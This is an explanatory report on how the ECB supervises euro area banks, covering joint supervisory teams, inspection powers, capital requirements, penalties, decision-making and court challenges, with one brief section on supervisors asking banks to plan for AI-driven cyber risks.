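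The shortage most affected the teams for smaller significant banks. Teams averaged 43.6 full-time staff for the largest and most complex banks and 4.8 in the lowest category, where some teams had fewer than two full-time national members. Most coordinators of small teams led two to four teams, and one led five. The ECB had sorted banks into categories using criteria that included size, complexity and links to other institutions. It gave little weight to a bank's riskiness and had not updated the data since 2013. A bank that was small by euro area standards but vital to its own country could therefore have a small team. The ECB could move such a bank into a higher category, but it had done so in only a few cases.

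The ECB also had little say over the quality of national staff. It could reject an appointment, but all 12 national supervisors that answered the auditors' questionnaire said it had never done so. It had no procedure for judging candidates, and national supervisors cited data protection rules when it asked about candidates' qualifications. The lack of rejections doesn't show that every candidate was good, because too few people were on offer and rejecting one would have left the ECB's own team shorter of staff.

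National supervisors dominated inspections even more. In the first ten months of 2015, ECB staff led 29 of the 235 inspections (12%), and the ECB supplied 8% of all the staff. Almost all the other inspections were led by staff from the bank's home supervisor or from the supervisor of a country where it had a subsidiary. Under the ECB's manual, national staff would lead inspections "as a rule", which the auditors considered out of keeping with the 2013 regulation. National leadership was lawful, since the ECB could choose either its own or national staff to lead, but so little ECB involvement left the outside check weak.

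Sending inspectors abroad was unattractive for national supervisors, which lost scarce staff for long periods and, until September 2015, had to pay some of the travel costs. The Supervisory Board then agreed to reimburse travel but not salaries. Five of the seven national supervisors that answered a question about this wanted salaries covered too. In February 2015 only three national supervisors could supply all the skills that inspections required, and one lacked nearly all of them. Of the people leading inspections and investigations of banks' internal risk models, 56% had less than three years' experience of leading them.

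The ECB accepted all the recommendations on teams and inspections, some with reservations:

| What the European Court of Auditors recommended | How the ECB replied |
|---|---|
| Amend the framework regulation to formalise national supervisors' staffing commitments | An amendment might be unnecessary, because national supervisors already had a duty to help, but the ECB did not rule one out |
| Develop ways to assess national staff before they join a team and while they serve in it | Agreed, but neither side had spare staff from which to choose the ideal person |
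| Build a central database of team members' skills and experience | Agreed, if the ECB could overcome legal limits on sharing personal data; it would study this first |
| Introduce a formal training curriculum and consider a certificate for supervisors | Agreed to the curriculum, but considered a certificate premature |
| Set the size and skills of each team according to risk | Agreed, but managers should keep some discretion |
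| Review the categories of banks regularly and update the data | Agreed; a review was under way |
| Put more ECB staff into inspections, and have more heads from outside the bank's home and host countries | Agreed, but the ECB would need more staff to meet all the demand |
| Fix the IT system for inspections and improve inspectors' skills | Agreed; new software would solve part of the problem |

The reservation about the first recommendation matters most because a general duty to cooperate does not specify how many staff a national supervisor must send. Without a binding number, the ECB has to negotiate for staff with authorities that also need them to supervise their own smaller banks.

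### What has changed since

Some of the faults were easy to correct. At first, national team members could not open the shared mailbox that banks used to send information to the team. The ECB fixed this in September 2016. Training has also become more systematic. The ECB now runs a foundation programme to give supervisors a consistent level of technical knowledge, and its second edition ended in June 2025.

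The ECB's dependence on national inspectors has fallen only slightly. In December 2025 it reported that national supervisors still provide around 85% of inspectors, compared with 92% of inspection staff in 2015. The ECB presents this as a strength because it brings local expertise to inspections that follow a common method. The argument has some merit, since inspectors may need to read loan files in Greek, for example. Staffing will probably not change quickly. In 2025 the ECB's supervisory arm filled only 22 longer-term posts through external recruitment, as it advertises most vacancies internally first.

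Supervision appears to have improved despite this dependence. The IMF's *Euro Area* (2025) concluded that banking supervision had become significantly stronger since the Fund's previous assessment in 2018. That judgement covers the whole system, including its methods and powers, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the joint teams alone.

### Towards a common supervisory culture

Mixed teams are meant partly to change how supervisors think. When a German and an Italian supervisor examine the same bank, each sees how the other would treat a doubtful loan, and the team can adopt the better method. Much of this learning is informal. Team members meet in Frankfurt, at national supervisors' offices and at the bank, take courses together and move between authorities.

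Angelika Sporenberg, a head of division at BaFin who had worked in joint teams from the start, assessed the results after almost four years in an article on BaFin's website. She found that supervisory practices had moved closer together and that colleagues understood each other's national particularities better. BaFin had learned more about foreign banking groups with subsidiaries in Germany, and what it saw in the teams could help it supervise the roughly 1,700 smaller German banks. But she also reported that coordination took more effort than before, final decisions took much longer to reach, and supervisory cultures and national laws still differed. Her remarks about delay and persistent differences are more credible than the rest of her account because she was writing for her employer and had little reason to dwell on failures.

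In February 2025 the Supervisory Board launched a "supervisory culture initiative". Its first plan, for 2025 and 2026, includes common training, more staff exchanges between the ECB and national supervisors, and clearer and more consistent communication. Managers are to set an example by concentrating on the most important risks. The ECB says its other reforms, which aim to make supervision simpler and quicker, depend on establishing a shared culture.

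The ECB concedes that inspection teams could still harmonise their practices further, as outside experts, national supervisors, banks and its own joint teams had all pointed out. It does not name any national habits that it wants to end. It also wants inspectors and joint teams to "speak with one voice" to banks, which suggests that they do not yet do so. Supervision is evidently still not uniform after more than ten years of joint work. Training and exchanges can bring supervisors' judgements closer together but cannot remove the differences between national laws.

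## What supervisors can see and what they can order

A bank in difficulty has reasons to withhold information from its joint supervisory team. The 2013 regulation therefore allows the ECB to demand documents, question staff and enter offices. The ECB can also order changes at a bank, such as holding more capital or removing a director.

### Documents, interviews and premises

Articles 10 to 13 of the regulation set out the ECB's powers of access. Under Article 10, the ECB can require a bank to supply any information the ECB needs for its supervisory tasks, once or at regular intervals, in a format the ECB specifies. The same duty applies to the bank's holding companies, the people who work for the group, and outside firms that carry out some of the bank's functions. None of them can refuse on grounds of professional secrecy, and an employee who hands over a client's file does not breach a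 duty of confidentiality. The ECB must share what it receives with the national supervisors concerned.

The power over outside firms has become more important as banks have moved their systems to cloud companies. In 2025 the ECB collected the banks' registers of technology suppliers for the first time. The registers confirmed that banks increasingly depend on a few providers that would be hard to replace. But the ECB's power to investigate under Article 11 covers only people and firms in participating states. If a cloud company kept its offices and records in the United States, the ECB would probably have to rely on the bank's contract with the company or on help from American authorities.

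In an investigation under Article 11, the ECB can examine and copy a bank's books and records and obtain explanations from its staff. For example, a loan officer must explain, if asked, why a struggling borrower received a third extension. The ECB can interview people outside the Article 10 list, such as the borrower, only if they consent.

Article 12 covers inspections at the bank's premises. The ECB must notify the national supervisor beforehand, but it does not have to warn the bank if a surprise visit would make the inspection more effective. Inspectors may enter any of the bank's business premises, and officials of the national supervisor have a right to take part. If someone at the bank blocks the inspectors, the national supervisor must help them under national law, if necessary by sealing rooms and records. If it lacks that power, it must ask another national authority for help.

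In some states, inspectors need a judge's permission before they can enter premises by force. Article 13 limits what the judge may examine. The judge checks that the ECB's decision is genuine and that the proposed force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the ECB why it suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the ECB's file, and only the EU courts can rule on whether the ECB's decision is lawful. Without these limits, a bank could ask a national court to reconsider any inspection it opposed.

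### Secrecy and the search in Ljubljana

People who supervise banks for the ECB must keep what they learn secret, even after they leave the job. The duty in Article 27 covers the Supervisory Board, ECB staff and staff on loan from the participating states, and contractors must accept equivalent rules. The ECB may share information with other authorities only where EU law would allow a national supervisor to do so. Secrecy prevents preliminary findings from causing a run on deposits, and bank managers are likely to speak more openly if they trust the supervisor to keep their answers confidential.

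In 2025 all supervised banks agreed to let the ECB disclose their Pillar 2 requirements. The ECB publishes scores only in aggregate, and its *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* merges two small categories of lender in its charts so that readers cannot work out individual banks' scores.

Documents that an international supervisor shares with national authorities may also need protection from the states themselves. On 6 July 2016, Slovenian investigators searched the country's central bank under orders from a Ljubljana court. They suspected the governor and some of the staff of abusing their powers during the 2013 restructuring of a Slovenian bank. The investigators took all the messages in the governor's email account, the electronic documents from 2012 to 2014 on the governor's office computer and laptop, and papers from the governor's office.

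The central bank objected that some of this material belonged to the ECB's archives, which an EU protocol makes inviolable, but the investigators continued without involving the ECB. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020) recounts that the ECB's president protested the same day and that three weeks later the ECB proposed a way to identify its documents and set them aside. The prosecutor regarded this as interference in the investigation. The ECB then went to the Slovenian courts and lost in all of them, including the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court. By June 2018 the police had finished examining the documents.

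The European Commission sued Slovenia in April 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled against Slovenia in December 2020. Slovenia had denied that the documents were part of the ECB's archives. The Court reasoned that the ECB and the national central banks cannot do their common work without constantly exchanging documents, so the protection covers documents connected with that work even when a national central bank holds them. Although the Commission could not point to a particular protected document among those seized, the Court inferred that there must have been some, because the investigators had taken so much and the governor sat on the ECB's Governing Council. It also held that Slovenia had breached its duty to cooperate, because it had neither let the ECB identify its documents nor returned them.

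The ruling does not shield officials from criminal investigation. National investigators can ask the ECB to waive the protection, and if it refuses, they can ask the EU courts to order access, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020). They can also still seize documents at a central bank that do not belong to the EU's archives.

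The case concerned the ECB's work as a central bank, and most of the documents dated from before the ECB supervised any banks. The same reasoning probably covers the papers of a joint supervisory team, because ECB and national staff share those just as closely. It is less certain to protect files at a supervisor such as BaFin, which is not a central bank. The ruling also came more than four years after the search, long after the police had read the documents, so a government willing to lose in court later could do the same again.

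### Inspections and model investigations in 2025

In 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections of significant banks. Lending was the most common subject, with 40 inspections, followed by governance with 31 and information technology with 22. Inspectors found that some banks had assigned the wrong risk weights to assets or had noticed too late that borrowers were getting into financial difficulty. The ECB concluded that risk management had improved overall but that inspections still revealed breaches of the rules and miscalculated risks.

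The ECB also launched 77 investigations of internal models. Banks use these models to calculate their own risk weights, by estimating how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. Suppose a bank has €40 billion of home loans with a risk weight of 35%, which gives €14 billion of risk-weighted assets. If its model produces a weight of 20% instead, risk-weighted assets fall to €8 billion, and at a capital requirement of 15% the bank needs €0.9 billion less capital. Because a bank gains from a model that makes its loans look safe, it needs the ECB's approval before using a new model or making a major change to an existing one.

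Each model investigation produced 16 findings on average, and the ECB rated almost half of them as highly severe. More than 90% of the investigations followed requests from banks, so banks considered most of these models ready for approval. The number of findings suggests that banks' internal checks miss many problems. The models may not have understated risk in every case, however, because the most common findings concerned how banks described their models, managed the related processes and validated the models.

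### A request to every bank about frontier AI

An inspection examines one bank in depth. The ECB can also put the same request to every bank and compare the answers. It did this in 2026 to address the risks from frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which make it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in IT systems, including those of banks. The ECB gave all the banks it supervises until the end of October to submit plans for dealing with these risks. According to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November, supervisors were assessing the plans to identify where banks needed to improve and intended to share examples of good practice with the industry.

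The ECB had already told banks its concerns. Buch (2026), in *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, told the European Parliament in July that defenders had less and less time to respond to an attack. She wanted banks' boards to take charge of the problem and argued that current profits gave banks room to invest. Earlier tests and inspections had found gaps in basic precautions, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and controlling access to systems. These gaps would expose banks to ordinary attackers too, and AI gives banks less time to close them.

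Supervisors can compare more than 100 plans to see which banks lag behind and which have found a good solution. But a plan describes what a bank intends to do, and a bank with poor defences may still write a good one. The ECB can send inspectors to check the defences themselves. Since 2025 it has also been responsible for overseeing tests in which specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into a bank's systems.

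### The yearly review and the capital demand

The joint supervisory team brings its information together in the yearly review (SREP), which has four elements:

- the business model, meaning whether the bank can keep earning enough money;
- governance and risk management, including the board's effectiveness and the quality of internal controls;
- risks to capital, such as bad loans, market losses, changes in interest rates and IT failures;
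- risks to liquidity and funding, meaning whether the bank can meet withdrawals and replace loans it has taken out.

Each bank receives an overall score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), with plus and minus grades around 2 and 3. In 2025 the average was 2.5, the best since 2016, according to the ECB. No bank scored 1, and about a quarter scored between 3 and 4. Three-quarters of the banks kept their 2024 score, while 19% improved and 6% got worse.

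The review also produces two capital figures. The Pillar 2 requirement is binding and covers risks that the general minimum does not cover or covers too little. Pillar 2 guidance is extra capital that the ECB expects a bank to hold but does not legally require. The amount depends partly on how much capital the bank would lose in a stress test.

Take a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. With the average ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets among significant banks, about 34%, its total assets would be close to €300 billion. In the 2025 review the median Pillar 2 requirement was 2.3% of risk-weighted assets and average guidance was 1.1%. At those rates the ECB would demand €2.3 billion and expect another €1.1 billion, or €3.4 billion together. This comes on top of the general minimum and of buffers that all banks or particular groups of banks must hold:

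| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets | Total capital (€ billion) | Minimum in CET1 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General minimum | 8% | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 2.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Buffers (approximate average) | 4.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Pillar 2 guidance | 1.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 15.8% | 15.8 | 11.3 |

The last column is lower because a bank may meet part of the general minimum and of the Pillar 2 requirement with weaker kinds of capital, such as certain long-term debts that absorb losses if the bank fails. If the bank has €10.5 billion of CET1 capital and enough of the weaker kinds, it exceeds the €10.2 billion of CET1 needed for the first three layers but is €0.8 billion short of the total including guidance. It has not broken a binding requirement, but its supervisors will want to know how it plans to close the gap.

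The ECB can raise the requirement because of a specific weakness. In the 2025 review, it added between 0.03% and 0.18% of risk-weighted assets for nine banks that had set aside too little for bad loans. It also added between 0.1% and 0.2% for six banks that had made too little progress in managing their loans to heavily indebted companies. For the bank in the example, an extra 0.18% would mean €180 million more capital.

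These differences are fairly small. For the middle half of banks, the part of the Pillar 2 requirement that they must meet with CET1 capital ranged from 1.1% to 1.4% of risk-weighted assets, the narrowest range in recent years. For the bank in the example, the difference between the two ends of that range is €300 million, or less than 3% of the total CET1 capital it needs. Banks may have become more alike, which would justify similar requirements. But a slightly higher capital requirement puts little pressure on a bank with weak controls, so the ECB also has to tell it directly what to fix.

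### From recommendation to fine

Under Article 16, the ECB can order a bank to hold more capital, improve its controls, set aside more money against particular loans, sell or shrink a risky business, limit bonuses, keep its profits or stop paying dividends. It can also remove directors who do not meet the legal standards. The ECB can act when a bank has broken a rule, when it has evidence that the bank is likely to break one within 12 months, or when the yearly review shows that the bank's controls, capital or liquidity do not adequately cover its risks.

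Supervisors usually start with a milder measure. Suppose inspectors find that a bank cannot add up how much its subsidiaries have lent to the same customer. The joint supervisory team may first recommend that the bank fix its data systems by a certain date. A recommendation is not legally binding, but the ECB can replace it with a binding order if the bank makes too little progress, or issue an order from the start if the weakness is severe. It can also attach a periodic penalty payment, which grows each day the bank fails to comply after the deadline.

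A periodic penalty is meant to make the bank comply, whereas a fine punishes it for a breach. Under Article 18, a fine can reach 10% of the bank's annual turnover, or twice the profit it made or the loss it avoided through the breach. Banks can contest penalties and other supervisory decisions.

The ECB has often threatened banks with periodic penalties over climate risk, such as the risk that floods will damage the buildings that secure a bank's loans. In 2023 and 2024 it issued 37 binding decisions on climate and nature-related risks, 31 of which threatened a daily penalty. The ECB says banks complied before the deadline in the vast majority of cases. The Spanish bank ABANCA missed the 2024 deadline the ECB had set for it to strengthen its process for identifying these risks, and in 2025 the ECB set the accumulated penalty at €187,650.

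That is a trivial sum for a significant bank, so the threat probably works mainly through publicity and the prospect of stricter orders. It also helps that the climate decisions required a better process for identifying risks, which banks could finish fairly quickly. Repairing old data systems takes longer. The ECB published detailed expectations on banks' risk data in May 2024 and still found insufficient progress in 2025, even though it had set up a clear escalation path with deadlines and interim targets.

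Actual fines are also far below the legal maximum. In 2025 the ECB fined five banks a total of €8.6 million. Four had breached ECB decisions on their credit risk models, and the fifth had reported miscalculated figures for market risk. The ECB can itself impose fines only for breaches of directly applicable EU law, including its own decisions. If a bank breaks a national law that carries out an EU directive, or if an individual is responsible, the ECB has to ask the national supervisor to open proceedings. It made four such requests in 2025. That year, one national supervisor imposed two penalties totalling €30 million following earlier requests, more than three times the ECB's own total.

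The ECB can also influence banks without issuing formal orders. When it has serious doubts about a proposed director, it may signal that it intends to refuse the appointment. The bank then usually withdraws the application, as happened in 30 cases in 2025, and the candidate is kept off the board without a recorded refusal.

### The 2023 criticism and the reforms

In 2023 outside experts reporting to the chair of the Supervisory Board criticised the yearly review of banks as slow and too much of a box-ticking exercise. Supervisors who have to fill in every part of a standard form have less time to investigate a loan portfolio that looks dangerous, and late results delay a bank's response.

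The ECB began reforming the review in 2024 and expected to finish in 2026. In 2025, teams spread their detailed assessments of 75% of the review's elements over several years. Banks received draft decisions by the end of July 2025 and final decisions by the end of October, six weeks earlier than in previous years. The decisions are shorter and focus on the most serious problems. Banks with a stable risk profile and no new requirements receive a letter instead of a formal decision.

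The ECB is also changing supervision outside the yearly review. Since early 2026 it has had a fast track for standard securitisations, in which it checks a sample afterwards, and it aims to approve the simplest capital transactions within two weeks. It cut the number of data points in one regular data request to banks by 18.5%. It is also reviewing its published guides, withdrawing outdated ones and making clear where they are not binding. In 2025, however, assessing a proposed director took 113 days on average, four days longer than in 2023.

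Faster supervision may be weaker if it saves time by overlooking problems, and the fall in the number of measures gives some reason for concern. In the 2025 review the ECB issued about 30% fewer new qualitative measures, which are instructions to correct a weakness rather than to hold more capital or liquidity. In 2026 the number fell by roughly another 50%, according to trend.at's *EZB* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA. If both figures count measures in the same way, the 2026 review produced only about a third as many as the 2024 review. The number of banks that received new measures fell from 100 to 78.

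The ECB says the decline occurred because the review now concentrates on serious weaknesses and supervisors deal with other findings during the year. This can explain only part of the decline, because the total number of new measures from all supervisory activities, including non-binding recommendations, also fell in 2025. Banks may have had fewer faults, as the improvement in average scores suggests, although about a quarter of them still had weak scores.

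Supervisors appear to have given banks fewer instructions in 2025 while still inspecting about as often and demanding as much capital as before. The ECB launched only two fewer on-site inspections than in 2024, and one fewer model investigation. The ECB (2026) announced in November that capital requirements would stay broadly stable in 2027, and trend.at puts the average CET1 requirement including guidance at 11.3% of risk-weighted assets, up from 11.2%. The ECB planned shorter, more targeted inspections for 2026, which could change how often it inspects.

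The number of measures is a crude guide, since a bank may gain more from fixing one serious fault than from answering ten minor recommendations. The number of serious faults that banks have actually corrected would be more useful. Yet most of the indicators that the ECB plans to publish on the reform cover things such as the length and timing of decisions and the use of digital tools, which could all improve even if banks didn't fix their weaknesses. In 2025 the ECB developed a separate framework for judging whether supervision works. Under it, each team should state at the outset what an activity is meant to change at the bank and how the team will measure the result. The ECB acknowledges that such results can be hard to observe, may take time to appear and depend on events outside its control.

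## How a supervisory decision is made and contested

A bank's joint supervisory team drafts any order to the bank. The order becomes binding once the Supervisory Board approves it and the Governing Council raises no objection. The bank can comment before the decision, and afterwards it can ask for an internal review or challenge the decision in court.

### The draft and the bank's right to be heard

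Suppose the hypothetical Dutch bank that has lent heavily against offices has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its supervisors want to raise its Pillar 2 requirement from 2.3% to 2.6% because it relies on old valuations of the buildings. The bank would need another €300 million of capital. The supervisors set out the facts, their objections and the legal basis in a draft decision.

Article 22 of the 2013 regulation requires the ECB to let the bank comment before it decides. The ECB may rely only on objections that the bank was able to answer. If the team later discovers that the bank also misjudged its tenants' finances, it must hear the bank again before using that point. The bank may see the ECB's file, except for confidential information and other firms' business secrets. It can therefore check which valuations the team used, but probably can't see the figures of the rivals the team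 compared it with.

If the bank replies that it revalued a third of the buildings in the spring and that the team used older figures, the team might reduce the increase to 0.2 percentage points, or €200 million. If the team rejects the argument, it should explain why, because the final decision must state its reasons.

Hearings and translation both take time. At the start of 2025, 32 of the 113 supervised groups had asked for formal decisions in an official language other than English. If waiting for a hearing could cause significant damage to the financial system, the ECB may adopt a provisional decision and hear the bank as soon as possible afterwards.

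### The Supervisory Board

The Supervisory Board has 27 votes. The 21 participating states have one each, regardless of size, and the other six belong to the chair, the vice-chair and four representatives of the ECB. The board decides by a simple majority of its members, and the chair has a casting vote in a tie. Where the national supervisor is not the central bank, someone from the central bank may also attend, but the two share one vote, as BaFin and the Bundesbank do for Germany.

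In the example, the Dutch supervisor can argue against the higher requirement but has only one vote. The six ECB members need the support of at least eight national supervisors to impose it, and fourteen national supervisors could outvote all six.

Equal votes protect small states from domination by large ones. They also mean that supervisors from small states help decide how much capital the largest French and German banks need, although the cost of a failure would fall mainly on other countries' taxpayers. But when the Board adopts general rules instead of decisions on single banks, the regulation requires a qualified majority, which takes population into account.

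All members must act in the interest of the Union as a whole, and they may not take instructions from a government or anyone else. National members still work for an authority at home, where they may have to defend a decision that hurts a domestic bank. Article 26, which governs the Board, does not bar them from voting on banks from their own state. The duty to act for the Union is hard to enforce, because a member protecting a domestic bank can usually present leniency as sound judgement. The voting rule is a stronger safeguard, since that member has to persuade 13 others.

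The Board takes most decisions by written procedure because there are too many to discuss in meetings. According to the ECB's annual report, it met 16 times in 2025, 11 of them by video, and sent the Governing Council drafts for 1,154 decisions on individual banks, or about 72 per meeting. In a written procedure, members normally have at least five working days to consider a draft. If three voting members object to the procedure, the draft goes on the agenda of the next meeting.

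A Steering Committee prepares the Board's meetings but cannot take decisions. Its members are the chair, the vice-chair, one other ECB representative and five national supervisors. The Board appoints the national supervisors for a year at a time so that all countries get a turn.

### The Governing Council's last word

The Supervisory Board makes most of the decisions in practice, but it cannot legally adopt them. The ECB received its supervisory tasks under Article 127(6) of the Treaty, which names the Governing Council and the Executive Board as the ECB's decision-making bodies. The 2013 regulation created the Supervisory Board, but a regulation ranks below the Treaty, so it could not give a new body the power to adopt final decisions.

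The European Commission pointed out in November 2012 that governments could remove some of these constraints by amending Article 127(6). An amendment could have separated supervisory decisions further from monetary policy and given non-euro states equal rights in the ECB's decisions.

Governments chose to avoid a treaty change and worked around the constraint with the non-objection procedure. The Supervisory Board sends a complete draft to the Governing Council and the national supervisors concerned at the same time. The draft becomes the ECB's decision unless the Governing Council objects within a set period of at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Governing Council must give written reasons for an objection, including any concerns about monetary policy. Under the ECB's 2018 manual, it can adopt a draft or object to it but cannot in principle modify it. In the Dutch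 example, the Governing Council could block the extra €300 million but could not itself reduce it to €100 million.

The Governing Council therefore needs to act only to stop a decision. In 2025 it received four or five drafts per working day on average, too many for governors to study closely. Cuomo accordingly calls the Supervisory Board the de facto decision-making body. The arrangement keeps supervisory decisions with people who know banks but leaves formal responsibility with a body that usually has not examined the case in detail.

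It also put participating non-euro states at a disadvantage, because they had a vote on the Supervisory Board but no seat on the Governing Council. The regulation gave them special procedures for disagreeing with a draft or an objection. No participating state needs these procedures now that Bulgaria has adopted the euro.

If the Governing Council objects to a draft and the national supervisors concerned disagree about the objection, a Mediation Panel is meant to resolve the dispute. The panel is also meant to help keep supervision separate from monetary policy. Each participating state chooses one member from the Governing Council or the Supervisory Board, and the panel decides by simple majority. Since every member sits on one of the two bodies in dispute, the panel is more like a negotiation between them than outside arbitration. Banks cannot bring cases to it.

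### Decisions by heads of unit

More than half of the ECB's supervisory decisions do not go to the Supervisory Board. In 2025, ECB managers known as heads of work units took 1,395 of the 2,549 decisions under powers that the Governing Council had delegated to them. The other 1,154 went through the non-objection procedure. The total includes 128 operations, such as opening a branch, that the ECB approved by not objecting before a legal deadline.

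Nearly half of all the decisions concerned the fitness of bank managers and directors:

| Subject | Share of decisions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of managers and directors | 48.8% | 1,244 |
| Capital | 11.2% | 285 |
| Internal models | 8.1% | 206 |
| Licences and large stakes | 7.7% | 196 |
| Reporting to supervisors | 7.5% | 191 |
| Powers under national law | 6.8% | 173 |
| Yearly review | 4.0% | 102 |
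| Other | 5.9% | 150 |

Many of these cases are routine. When an experienced banker with a clean record joins a board, 27 senior supervisors have little to add to the assessment. Delegation leaves them more time for cases such as a weak bank resisting a capital demand.

The ECB is delegating more supervisory decisions. *Decision (EU) 2026/564 of the European Central Bank on delegation of powers* (2026) allows heads of unit to approve mergers, divisions and purchases of material holdings that involve significant banks, if the operation has only a limited effect on capital, liquidity and governance. Refusals and complex or sensitive cases stay with the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council.

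This rule protects banks by preventing a single manager from blocking a merger. It also makes approval slightly easier than refusal, because a satisfied manager can sign the decision, while one with doubts has to prepare the case for the Supervisory Board and defend it there. Written criteria limit this risk, but someone still has to judge whether a case is sensitive. National supervisors also lose their vote on delegated decisions, so another country's supervisor has less chance to notice that the ECB is treating similar banks differently.

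Delegation may save relatively little time, because a written procedure and the non-objection period together normally take about 15 working days, while the average assessment of a proposed director lasted 113 days in 2025. Most of the delay must therefore arise earlier, while supervisors collect information and assess the candidate.

### Review inside the ECB

A bank that disagrees with a decision has one month to ask the Administrative Board of Review to examine it, as does anyone else whom the decision directly and individually concerns. The review board has five members with experience in banking or supervision, and at least three must agree on an opinion. The ECB appoints members for five years and can extend their term once. Current staff of the ECB and of national supervisors cannot serve.

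The review board checks whether the decision complies with the regulation in procedure and substance, but it has to respect the ECB's discretion. It could object if the ECB had ignored the Dutch bank's new valuations, but hardly just because it would have chosen an increase of 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.3.

The opinion must be ready within two months and is not binding. The Supervisory Board has to take it into account and then propose a new decision, which may repeal the old one, amend it or repeat it. The proposal goes through the non-objection procedure again. Meanwhile, the original decision normally applies, so the Dutch bank would have to meet the higher requirement. The Governing Council can suspend a decision if the review board proposes this, which has happened once, in 2020.

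In 2025 the review board delivered five opinions, and all five proposed replacing the contested decision with an identical one. Three of the cases concerned sanctions and enforcement, one concerned the classification of banks as significant, and one the ECB's use of powers under national law. The record since 2014 is more mixed:

| What the review board proposed or found | 2014–2019 | 2020–2025 | Total |
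|---|---|---|---|
| An identical decision | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| An amended decision or better reasoning | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Repeal, with or without a new decision | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Request inadmissible | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total opinions | 28 | 16 | 44 |

These figures can give the impression that the review board simply approves the ECB's decisions. Excluding inadmissible requests, the board proposed some change in 10 of 23 cases up to 2019 but in only 2 of 13 since then. Its members are also close to the ECB. Two of the five in 2025, including the chair, Pentti Hakkarainen, had previously represented the ECB on the Supervisory Board.

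The same figures are also consistent with a more favourable explanation. The review board asked for changes in a third of all admissible cases, so it does not simply approve whatever the ECB decides. The later decline may mean that the ECB learned from the early opinions and began to explain its decisions better. Banks can also correct mistakes at the hearing, so the remaining disputes may be mostly ones in which the ECB has a good case.

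Sixteen opinions in six years are too few to settle the matter, and they come from a tiny, self-selected share of decisions. The table also combines changes to a decision's substance with improvements to its reasoning, so some apparent successes may have left a bank with the same obligation. The review board is probably better at repairing poorly explained decisions than at overturning supervisors' judgements, which its mandate largely protects. For banks, a review is still quicker and more discreet than a lawsuit, which could alarm depositors and investors.

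### Which court hears the case

A bank can sue whether or not it has asked for a review. Challenges to ECB decisions go to the General Court of the European Union, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. National courts hear challenges to national supervisors' decisions on smaller banks.

The division is harder to apply when both levels contribute to one decision. If someone wants to buy a large stake in a bank, the national supervisor assesses the buyer and proposes an answer, and the ECB decides. A mistake in the national assessment can end up in the ECB's decision. The buyer might then want to challenge the proposal in a national court and the decision in an EU court, and the two courts could disagree.

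Silvio Berlusconi owned a large stake in the Italian financial group Mediolanum through his holding company, Fininvest. After his 2013 conviction for tax fraud, Italian authorities decided that he no longer had the good repute required of a major owner and ordered that the stake be cut to below 10%. Italy's highest administrative court annulled that order in March 2016. By then Mediolanum had merged into its subsidiary, Banca Mediolanum, so the stake was now in the bank itself. The Bank of Italy treated this as a new acquisition and proposed that the ECB oppose it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the ECB did so on 25 October 2016.

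Berlusconi and Fininvest sued the ECB in the EU courts. They also returned to the Italian court, arguing that the Bank of Italy's proposal violated the judgment they had won there. The Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether it could hear that claim. In case C-219/17, decided in December 2018, the Court of Justice ruled that the Italian court could not. The ECB alone had the power to decide, and the Bank of Italy's proposal did not bind it. The EU courts therefore had to review the whole procedure, including any defects in the national proposal that affected the ECB's decision.

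The outcome would be different if the national act bound the EU institution, because a national court would then have to review that act. What counts is who has the real power to decide:

| Decision | Who decides | Which courts review it |
|---|---|---|
| A capital demand on a significant bank | The ECB | EU courts |
| Opposition to the purchase of a large stake in any bank | The ECB, after a national proposal that does not bind it | EU courts, which also examine the national proposal |
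| Rejection of a licence application that fails the conditions in national law | The national supervisor | National courts |
| An ordinary measure against a smaller bank | The national supervisor | National courts |

Having one court review the whole procedure prevents contradictory judgments, but EU judges must interpret national law and assess a national authority's work. Buyers also lose the chance to challenge a proposal in a familiar court before the ECB acts on it.

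After the ruling on jurisdiction, the General Court dismissed the challenge to the ECB's decision in May 2022, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) ruled on appeal that the ECB could not lawfully oppose the holding. The merger had left Berlusconi's stake unchanged, so he had not acquired anything in 2016. He had kept a holding that he bought before the relevant EU rules became part of Italian law, and those rules did not apply retroactively. The judgment came almost eight years after the ECB's decision and more than a year after the death of Berlusconi, whose heirs had continued the case.

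### Crédit Agricole and the missing calculation

In July 2018 the ECB fined the French bank Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries a total of €4.8 million. The banks had counted newly issued shares as CET1 capital without first getting the supervisor's permission. They challenged both the fines and the finding that they had broken the rules.

According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court delivers its first four judgments* (2020), the judges upheld the ECB's findings of breaches but annulled all three fines because the ECB had not explained them adequately. The ECB had described the seriousness and duration of the breaches and mentioned mitigating circumstances, but it had not explained how it calculated the amounts. It had also not stated the size of each bank, which it considered particularly relevant. The judges held that proper reasons were even more important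 because the ECB had wide discretion and could impose fines of up to 10% of the group's annual turnover. Without those reasons, the court could not tell whether the fines were proportionate.

The banks appealed because the judgment still found them at fault. They argued, among other things, that their shares were of a type on the European Banking Authority's public list of eligible capital. Crédit Agricole also relied on a 2019 change in the law, under which a bank needs permission only for the first issue of a type of share and can give notice of later ones. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Crédit agricole SA and Others v European Central Bank* (2021), the new rule did not help because the bank had counted all three share issues as capital on 30 June 2016 but did not receive permission for even the first two until 26 July.

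The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in June 2021. The ECB (2022) then fined the parent company, Crédit Agricole, €4,275,000 for the same breach. After four years of litigation, its fine was less than 1% below the original €4,300,000. A court can thus annul a decision for poor reasoning without changing much for the bank, because the ECB may decide again and explain itself better.

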